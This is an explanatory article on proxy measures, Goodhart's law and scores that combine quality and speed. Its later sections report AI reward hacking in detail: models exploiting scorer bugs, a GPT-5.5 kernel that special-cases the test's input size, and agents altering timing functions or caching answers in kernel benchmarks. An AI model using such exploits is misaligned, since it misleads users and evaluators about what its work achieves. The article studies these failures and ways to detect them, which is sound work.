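# Choosing objective functions that resist gaming: combining quality and speed in one score

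## Objective functions, proxy measures and gaming

An objective function is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a single number, which an optimiser then tries to raise. The optimiser may be a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network, a team of engineers choosing between two versions of a website, or office staff whose pay depends on a target. The designer starts with a purpose, such as a search company's aim of helping people find what they came for or an employment office's aim of getting people into work. These purposes are slow or expensive to measure directly, so the designer chooses something countable that usually goes along with them, such as clicks or cases closed.

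A proxy measure can rise without any progress toward the goal it stands for. Choosing an objective function is harder when the designer cares about two things, such as accuracy and speed, because the function must also set how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth.

Four definitions cover all of these cases:

- The true goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it.
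- A proxy measure is a measurable quantity that the designer uses in place of the true goal. An objective function takes one or more proxy measures and returns one number.
- Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for behaviour that scores well. More training steps, more experiments or bigger bonuses all add to it.
- Gaming is raising the proxy measure in ways that do not serve the true goal. When a trained AI system does it, researchers usually speak of reward hacking.

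Wang, Tian and colleagues use a narrower version of the last definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). They reserve "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation raises the proxy and makes the true result worse. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "hackable" if, for some pair of behaviours, it ranks the truly worse one higher, even if no system has yet found a way to exploit this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) repeats their definition.

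### The loop

A designer has a goal and picks a measure that seems to track it. An optimiser then repeatedly tries variations in behaviour and keeps those that raise the measure. The designer's evidence that the measure tracks the goal comes from behaviour before optimisation began, and optimisation changes that behaviour. Nothing in this loop checks the behaviour against the goal unless a person does.

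Reinforcement learning runs this loop inside a computer. A model tries something and receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The model's way of choosing what to do in each situation is its policy. For language models working on mathematics or code, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out the usual recipe. The model writes several answers to one question, the verifier marks each 1 or 0, and the algorithm computes for each answer

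advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

and pushes the model towards answers with a positive advantage and away from the rest. If the verifier passes one answer in four, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing answer gets roughly +1.7 and each of the others −0.6. The arithmetic is the same whether the passing answer was correct or merely got past the verifier.

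Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran the loop in small grid worlds where they could see both the proxy and the goal. In one of them, Boat Race, the designer wants laps of a track. The observed reward, which training raises, pays the model for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction. A hidden reward, which plays no part in training, scores progress round the track. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile. Their observed reward levelled off at about +22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, against roughly +50 for a model that completes laps. (The larger model's run stopped before it had fully converged.)

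The hidden reward had not fallen, since the untrained models had already scored near the minimum. It is therefore arguable whether this was reward hacking under the narrower definition. The broader definition clearly covers it and is more useful for speed scores, because a system that rushes out worthless answers may perform no worse on the true goal than it did before.

A ranking algorithm sets the order in which a site shows videos, products or search results, and people do part of the optimising. An engineer changes the ranking formula, and the site shows the old order to one random group of visitors and the new order to another. After a week or two, the company keeps whichever version drew more clicks. A company that runs hundreds of these experiments and keeps the winners is searching for formulas that draw clicks. If misleading headlines draw clicks, the company will tend to keep formulas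 that rank them higher, even if nobody involved intends any gaming.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell described an employment office where managers first rated staff by the number of cases they handled, and interviews became quick and ineffective. When managers instead rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Placements were much closer to the office's goal than cases handled, but staff could still game them.

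Room for gaming is hard to eliminate because a score discards information. Different behaviours can earn the same number, as when a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark, an example from Wang and colleagues. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, optimisation will tend to find it. How soon depends on how hard the score is optimised. A modest training run of the sort that Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* scores 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in total, whereas an office manager may review a few dozen people once a year.

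### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart was a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In a first-person account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

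Goodhart meant this as a humorous, throwaway line, and he said it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also granted that the oil shock and violent swings in interest rates would have disturbed some of the relationships anyway. But the relationships can also break down partly because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes, and money can then move out of whatever category the central bank is counting. Goodhart added that authorities who have set a target have a reason to overlook manipulation, so that they can claim success.

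The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people have turned it into a target. She was writing about audit in British universities and building on work by Keith Hoskin. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places the line in her discussion of examination results. Goodhart had described only a tendency, and only in a relationship between two quantities. Strathern's sentence omits both qualifications and, taken literally, is too strong. Campbell, for example, thought that some official figures, including the US census and the cost-of-living index, remained fairly reliable in use.

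Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's, since he presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He held that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The last part goes beyond Goodhart's law, because it means a target can spoil the activity as well as the measurement. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test. The scores no longer measured what the pupils knew, and lesson time was spent memorising answers. Campbell took his evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal, and neither man offered a proof. Both laws are warnings about what tends to happen, and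 neither gives a rate.

### Measurement noise and weak systems

A measure can mislead without any gaming if it is noisy, meaning that its scoring errors do not depend on anything the system does beyond being right or wrong. Suppose a verifier passes a fraction *p* of wrong answers and fails a fraction *q* of right ones. A wrong answer then earns *p* on average and a right one earns 1 − *q*, a difference of 1 − *p* − *q*. If both error rates are 20%, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. Right answers still earn more, and the main effect of the noise is slower learning.

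Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even with the rewards flipped on 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only a delay, so noisy rewards are not always harmless.

Gaming requires an error that the system can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting faults in an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. Random faults, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning. They then had the verifier pass any answer that contained a chosen word. Training with a clean verifier brought accuracy to 85.6%, but accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". Each word came with its own way of answering. The models used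 "Certainly" to open answers with mostly sound working, whereas "python" came with a habit of writing code and making up its output. The initial error rate did not predict the damage, as one fault that was rare at the start still led to collapse.

Unlike a system that games its proxy, one that is too weak for its task usually scores badly on the proxy as well as the goal. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, untrained models did poorly on the observed reward, and a gap between observed and hidden reward appeared only with training. Gaming often takes some skill. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*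 (2026) treats this skill as something a model acquires in training. The model becomes able to judge whether a solution does the task, predict whether the scorer will accept it, and find ways to raise the score without doing the task. A model with this skill can also use it to do the task and satisfy the scorer.

Running a task many times helps to distinguish unreliability from a consistent wrong aim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually took at least 30 samples per question and split the error into bias (the same wrong result each time) and variance (results that scatter). A system that has settled on an exploit should show mainly bias, but bias alone does not prove that a system is gaming its objective. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, smaller models kept walking into water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Their error was consistent,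 but the observed reward equalled the true score in that world, so there was no gap to exploit. Identifying gaming therefore requires measuring the true goal as well as the proxy, even if only on a small sample.

### Three policies

One example of the trade-off between quality and speed is a system that has to answer a long series of yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". It can follow one of three policies.

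| Policy | Time per question | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 second | 50% |
| Steady | 4 seconds | 90% |
| Slow | 10 seconds | 97% |

Quick answers questions without reading them, by flipping a coin. It gets half of them right, but its answers are useless because they don't depend on the questions.

If the objective function counts only accuracy, Quick scores 0.50, Steady 0.90 and Slow 0.97. Slow wins, and would still win if it took an hour per question. If the objective function counts only time, with fewer seconds better, Quick wins even though it is no more accurate than a coin flip, and only a faster system could beat it. Many designers would choose Steady, but it wins under neither score. By Skalse and colleagues' test, time alone is a hackable proxy for any designer who prefers Steady to Quick.

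The example also shows how gaming can be confused with weakness. A system that flips coins is weak if it can do no better, but it is gaming if it could follow Steady and flips coins because only time counts. Random scoring errors do not change the accuracy ranking here. If a verifier misjudges one answer in five, whether right or wrong, the averages become 0.50, 0.74 and 0.78, in the same order as before. An exploitable error can change the ranking. For example, a verifier that is otherwise accurate but passes anything it receives within two seconds would give Quick a perfect score.

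Slow gets seven more answers right per hundred than Steady but takes six seconds longer per question. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra time depends on what the answers are for and how much the delay matters, which the table doesn't show. Choosing between the policies requires a rule for trading accuracy against time, and the later sections score Quick, Steady and Slow under each rule they examine.

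## Why a rising score can hide a worsening result

Designers check a proxy measure on behaviour sampled before optimisation. Optimisation then makes the highest-scoring behaviour common, though it may have been rare in that sample.

### A rare answer that outscores better ones

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model can answer a question in three ways. Each answer has a true quality and some amount of a spurious feature, which raters happened to favour although it does not improve quality. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

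| Answer | Share before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, and its correlation with quality across everything the model writes before training is high, at about 0.88. A reviewer who read 50 of these answers would have a 36% chance of not seeing C. But C has the highest reward and the lowest quality, so an optimiser that fully maximises the reward ends up giving C every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

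It does not fall straight away. Gans models training as multiplying each answer's probability by exp(reward ÷ λ) and rescaling, where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model's original answers. A smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. Working the formula through at several values gives:

| λ | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
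| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light training mostly replaces B with A, which helps. Once B is nearly gone, the main way left to raise the reward is to replace A with C. The reward rises with each row of the table, including by about 0.02 as quality falls from 0.861 to 0.4. Someone who watched only the reward would see slow, steady progress.

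### Four routes to failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional route is the mildest. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores means choosing partly for noise. Suppose a company ranks its support staff by how fast they close tickets, because skilled staff tend to be faster. Speed also depends on who happened to get the easy tickets. If skill and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

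expected skill = average skill + (score − average score) × skill variance ÷ (skill variance + luck variance)

If skill and measurement error have equal variances, people who score ten points above average are typically only five points above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant think every inexact measure has this problem. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four forms of Goodhart's law to correct for, since a designer who knows the variances can discount the scores accordingly.

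With this kind of noise, a higher score still means more skill on average, so the score exaggerates progress but doesn't hide a decline. Noise with more extreme errors can hide one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

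In the extremal route, optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where anyone checked the proxy. Suppose insurance assessors take between 20 and 40 minutes over a claim, and the faster ones make fewer mistakes because they are more experienced. The insurer therefore rewards its new software for speed, and the software gets down to five seconds by skipping the supporting documents. The insurer may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship that looked straight between 20 and 40 minutes. Or the relationship itself may change once the software stops reading the documents. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate cases, and more data from the old range would help only with the first.

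*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. Answer C is a small example of extremal failure. Wang and colleagues describe the same process in large models, where strong optimisation leads to kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

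Causal failure comes from acting on the measure. Suppose well-staffed support centres give both quick first replies and good solutions. A manager who wants better solutions orders quicker first replies, and the centre sets up an automatic acknowledgement. Reply time drops to seconds, but the solutions are no better. The manager also can no longer judge staffing from reply time, which used to be a fairly good indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly, because the intervention changes the relationship. Their example is a developer who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind.

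The adversarial route requires another party with different aims. Suppose a factory pays a contractor for every fault it repairs within an hour. The contractor can leave a small fault behind on each visit and return the next week for another quick repair. Recorded repairs rise and repair times fall, but the machines break down more often. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

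People can game a score even if the person measuring doesn't pay them. For example, a software vendor who knows that a buyer will pick the fastest system on a published set of questions can store the answers. The ways a score can rise while the result worsens often occur together, and it can be hard to tell which one caused the problem.

### Paying for one task out of two

In Donald Campbell's example of an employment office, staff neglected the hardest cases once managers counted placements. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom later modelled this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a bonus on a measured task means the worker gives up more by spending time on anything else, so the unmeasured tasks get less effort. An employer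 who cares enough about the unmeasured work may do best to pay a flat wage.

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) expresses the mismatch, or distortion, as the angle θ between two vectors. One lists how much an extra unit of effort on each task adds to what the employer values, and the other lists how much it adds to the measure that determines pay.

A calculation with two tasks shows how large a loss the angle causes. A worker puts effort into care (*c*) and speed (*s*). The result is worth 4*c* + 3*s* to the employer, and the effort costs the worker (*c*² + *s*²) ÷ 2. Ignoring risk, the best combination is *c* = 4 and *s* = 3, which produces a value of 25 at a cost of 12.5, leaving a surplus of 12.5.

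If the employer measures only speed and pays a bonus of *b* per unit, the worker chooses *s* = *b* and *c* = 0. The surplus is then 3*b* − *b*²/2. At *b* = 3 it peaks at 4.5, which is 36% of the best possible. Raising the bonus further makes the worker faster, but the surplus shrinks and reaches zero at *b* = 6.

The largest share of the surplus that the employer can secure is the squared cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For (4, 3) and (0, 1), the cosine is 0.6, which gives the 36%. A measure of 3*c* + 4*s* has the two weights the wrong way round, but its cosine is 0.96, so the employer can still secure 92%. In this example, leaving care out loses far more of the surplus than weighting it badly.

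The angle depends only on what the worker's effort changes. A busy season can raise both measured output and the employer's profits, so a strong correlation between them doesn't show what a bonus would do. The calculation also assumes that the worker cares only about pay and effort. That assumption is too bleak for most people, but it fairly describes an algorithm that trains a model on a single number.

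### The same angle in reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) also uses an angle, to explain why the true reward often rises and then falls during training. The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy can then be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is a linear function of its point, so raising a reward means moving through the solid in a particular direction.

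Training on a proxy reward starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, beyond which no policy exists, and turns to run along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. With further training, the path reaches more faces, and the true reward may start falling at each turn. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

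The same picture helps explain a theorem by Skalse and colleagues (2022), whose definition of a hackable proxy came up earlier. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise it, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment and true reward. (A proxy is trivial if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.) If two directions differ at all, they rank some pair of points in the solid in opposite orders.

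This reasoning requires a full range of policies, including random mixtures. If only a few policies are permitted, an imperfect proxy can be safe. Suppose a designer values Quick at 0 per question, Slow at 0.6 and Steady at 1, and a proxy scores them 0, 0.3 and 1. The proxy ranks all three correctly. But if a system can also follow Quick on half the questions and Steady on the rest, that mixture is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5. The proxy then ranks it above Slow, which is worth 0.6 but scores only 0.3.

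A hackable proxy may cause no harm in a given training run. Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies at varying distances from the true reward in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They drew the rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate for scores that people design with some care.

The paper also derives a rule for when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled through the solid drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the paper's experiments, the rule always prevented the fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. Because the rule has to work for every true reward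 within the angle θ, it often stops training while the actual one is still rising. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### The rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those comparisons to serve as proxies.

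One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-*n*, which means writing *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With Gans's three answers, the best of 4 has an average quality of 0.84 and the best of 100 has 0.47. Gao and colleagues found that the score from the large model followed

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it wears off. The score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, their other method, *d*(α − β log *d*) fitted better.

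Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data led to better true scores. Ordinary regressional error cannot explain the fall in the true score, they noted, because with that kind of error the true score keeps rising with the proxy. The fall must have had another cause, or the noise must have included more extreme errors. However, their "true" score was also a model's output, so the curves show how two reward models diverge. Human judgement might diverge from the proxy sooner or later than that.

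### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how much detail a designer would need to include in the goal to keep the result from worsening as the score rises. Their theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system acted, such as a score based on the final answer and the time taken. It assumes a system that knows its environment and maximises its proxy perfectly.

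Their definition of catastrophe rests on a comparison. A policy chosen in complete ignorance is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. A perfect optimiser pursuing an arbitrary reward is much worse, because it may rearrange the world for the sake of something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold *V* between these two levels of performance. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least

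(1 ÷ *p*) × *D*(*V*, ε)

bits of information about the true reward. Here *p* is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. The value ε lies slightly above what a perfect optimiser achieves with an arbitrary reward, and *D* is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *V* and ε.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With *V* = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suppose that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the proxy would need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable. These larger figures are informal guesses, unlike the bound, which is proved.

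The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is terrible doesn't help predict the reward of a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same value. The bound has the same form but tends to be smaller, although Marklund and colleagues argue that it would still be very large in practice.

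Their third theorem is more encouraging. However little information a designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limited level of optimisation pressure beats the ignorant policy. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best ignorant policies differ in how well they turn out. It gives no method for finding the right proxy or level of pressure.

### Whether the proxy is to blame

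Several of these results suggest that using a proxy may not in itself be the problem. Moderate training on Gans's flawed reward raised quality from 0.743 to 0.861, and in about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell after a rise.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* starts from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) about proxies that count only some of the features that matter. If resources are limited and every feature uses some of them, maximising the proxy drives all the uncounted features to their lowest possible level. A score that counts only time does this to accuracy. Quick is right on half of the yes/no questions, and a system would need some idea of the answers to do worse.

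Maximising one feature alone can make the overall result better or worse than before, depending on the starting point. Neth's example has two features, which might represent speed (*x*) and care (*y*). The goal is to maximise *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Maximising speed alone gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, a total of 4.25. An organisation that began with 3 of each sees its total fall from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, its total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, although it could have reached 6.64 by balancing the two.

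Neth's condition for harm is that some feature the score doesn't count is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This seems likely to hold for accuracy in most working systems, since few people would accept answers no better than coin flips for any gain in speed. Even where it holds, the theorem describes only the result of full maximisation, not when the decline begins.

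The objection is correct, but it gives little reassurance about any particular score. Harm requires both a proxy that omits or mismeasures something valuable and enough pressure to exploit the gap, and you can't tell from the proxy's value alone when the pressure has become too great. Neth prefers to stop when things get worse, improve the proxy and start again. That works only if somebody can tell that things are getting worse, and Neth warns that the effects may be delayed. Delay is a problem for speed scores because the time saved shows up at once, while the mistakes may take weeks to surface.

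## How speed scores reward wrong output

Designers can precisely time everything a system does with almost no effort. Checking whether the work is right usually takes much longer, so they check only part of it, such as a sample of the answers or a program's output on a few inputs. If the score rewards speed, the easiest way to raise it is often to skip work that the check doesn't cover.

Suppose a safety inspection has 100 equally long steps, and a supervisor's checklist covers 60 of them. An inspector who does only those 60 passes every check in 60% of the time. To save as much time honestly, the inspector would have to do all 100 steps about 1.7 times as fast. Skipping steps is easier, and an optimiser that tries enough variations will probably find that shortcut.

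Speed also leaves more room for improvement than accuracy does. A system that is right 97% of the time can gain at most three percentage points of accuracy, but its possible speedup has no upper limit, because a system that does nothing takes almost no time.

### Answers per minute

The simplest speed score counts output per minute. The three policies for yes/no questions produce:

| Policy | Answers per minute | Correct answers per minute | Wrong answers per minute |
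|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Steady | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Slow | 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

Quick, which flips a coin, easily beats Steady on answers per minute. Counting only correct answers doesn't fix this, because Quick still scores more than twice as much as Steady. Even with perfect accuracy, Steady would score 15 and still lose. A system that never made a mistake would have to answer in under two seconds to beat Quick.

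Quick wins because its 30 wrong answers a minute don't lower its score (a later section covers penalties for errors). The score also treats questions as unlimited. With only 100 questions, Quick gets 50 right and Steady gets 90, and each of Quick's mistakes uses up a question that Steady would probably have answered correctly.

Guessing scores lower when there are more possible answers. One random guess per second among *n* options gives 60 ÷ *n* correct answers a minute. If Steady's accuracy stays the same, guessing still beats Steady with four options (15 a minute) but loses with five (12 a minute). On an open-ended task, such as writing a program, a blind guess is almost never right, but the score can still reward wrong output because in practice it counts whatever passes the check. A weak check can be about as easy to pass as a yes/no question.

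### Programs for graphics chips

Some of the clearest evidence comes from AI systems that write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. A GPU program, or kernel, splits an operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, into many parts that run at once. AI models repeat these operations constantly, so a faster kernel can save a lot of money.

In a typical benchmark, a language model receives a working version of an operation, written in the popular software library PyTorch, and has to write a faster one. An evaluation program runs both on test inputs and checks that the outputs match within a small tolerance. If they do, it calculates

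speedup = baseline time ÷ new program's time

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that wrote kernels up to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. It walked back the claim after outsiders found problems with the results. The system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check.

In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford re-examined KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 such problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete AI models. They tested seven language models in May 2026. Each model made five separate attempts at each problem, without feedback, and the fastest correct attempt counted.

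The largest speedup was 374-fold, on an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test. If so, the program returned the input unchanged, and otherwise it ran a genuine kernel. Zhang and colleagues consider this deliberate, since an honest mistake would be unlikely to include a check for the test's dimensions. By comparison, one of GPT-5.5's genuine successes merged seven steps of a similar operation into one and was 8.5 times as fast as the baseline.

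### Hidden tests and a fairer baseline

Zhang and colleagues made two corrections. They first added hidden tests, which ran each program on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A program that failed on any of these four sets of inputs no longer counted as correct. The ReLU shortcut failed on negative inputs.

They kept the input dimensions fixed because writing a kernel for one particular size is a normal, legitimate way to make it faster, and testing other sizes would have penalised it. Testing other sizes would also have missed the ReLU shortcut, which failed only at the size used in the test.

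The other correction concerned the baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and PyTorch users can turn them on for ordinary calculations with a single setting and negligible loss of accuracy. KernelBench had left the setting off, so a program could appear much faster than PyTorch just by using those circuits. Its output and measured time were correct, but the speedup overstated what the model had achieved.

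With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times the baseline speed to 0.88. It was still the best of the seven models, but its programs were now slower than PyTorch on average. The reason for the fall depended on the type of problem:

| GPT-5.5's speedup | Original score | Cut from hidden tests | Cut from fairer baseline | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 15% | 23% | 0.90 |
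| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 3% | 47% | 0.85 |

Each percentage cut applies to the speedup left after the previous cut. Zhang and colleagues applied the hidden tests first for single operations and the fairer baseline first for chains. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the hidden tests account for about 38% of the fall on single operations but only 5% on chains. Most of the lost speedup had therefore come from an unfairly slow baseline, so it would be wrong to cite the whole drop from 1.43 to 0.88 as evidence of cheating.

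The results are similar when counted by problem. On 21.2% of the 250 problems, only the baseline mattered, at least halving some model's speedup. On 11.6%, only the hidden tests mattered, because some model's program passed the original check but failed them. Both mattered on another 2.4%.

Some programs that failed the hidden tests contained ordinary numerical mistakes. In one case, GPT-5.5 measured the spread of a set of numbers with a formula that needs fewer passes through memory but loses accuracy when the numbers are large or very small. The formula worked well enough on inputs between 0 and 1. Nothing suggests that the choice was an attempt to fool the test, but a speed score favours this formula over the slower, safer one either way.

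### When the check is stricter or the task is flawed

A stricter check can also raise a speed score without making anything faster. When Zhang and colleagues cut the permitted numerical error to a tenth, the share of single operations that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average was calculated only over solved problems, and the stricter check had removed many of the slow ones. Any score built this way rewards a system for failing its slowest tasks.

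Three of the chains were also flawed because their operations cancelled out, so the correct output was always zero. GPT-5.5 wrote programs that just returned zeros, with speedups of 34, 71 and 235. These programs gave the right output for every input, so no hidden test could have caught them. Zhang and colleagues removed the three problems because solving them took algebra and no skill at writing kernels. But returning zeros would have been an excellent solution for a user who needed those calculations.

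After both corrections, 453 programs still beat the baseline. Two language models reviewed their code, and both flagged the same six as cheating. The researchers found that two of the six were legitimate and four, or 0.9% of the 453, were not. One of the four matched numbers with the wrong rows of a table, but its output barely changed because it was an average over about a billion random entries.

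More than four programs may well have been faulty. One of the two judges flagged another 34 programs and the other flagged another 8. Zhang and colleagues say the 8 contained incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. When the researchers had models rewrite the four confirmed cases without seeing the test inputs, the exploits disappeared.

Hidden tests add less in some other settings. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work spotted clear cases of cheating very effectively, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. A hidden test helps only if it differs from the visible tests in the way the system exploited. Negative inputs provided that difference for ReLU, but a designer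 has to think of including them.

The low corrected scores are also weak evidence of the limits of what models can do. When the task required a lower-precision number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits automatically, GPT-5.5 beat the baseline by a factor of 1.63 on chains of operations, with the hidden tests in place. GPT-5.5 and several of the other models also have successors now.

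### Tampering with the clock

In KernelBench, the exploits mostly took advantage of the correctness check. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports many that interfered with the timing. The NVIDIA team collected 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and had AI agents submit programs, see the results and try again over several rounds. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for gaming the evaluation.

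| Kind of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the functions that report the time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer does not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving the answer during the correctness check and reusing it in the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |

Rarer kinds of rejected submissions included programs that did the calculation properly once, to pass the check, and skipped it afterwards. The two kinds in the middle of the table falsified the measured time and made up 40% of the rejected submissions. Time is easy to measure exactly only if the system can't interfere with the timing, and here the agents' code ran alongside the code that timed it.

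The most common exploit is also the most debatable, because many calculations don't need full precision. Lin and colleagues allow programs to use less if the results stay within tight limits, and some of the 259 programs might have been accurate enough for a user who could accept looser ones. The 14.5% includes only exploits the researchers knew how to detect.

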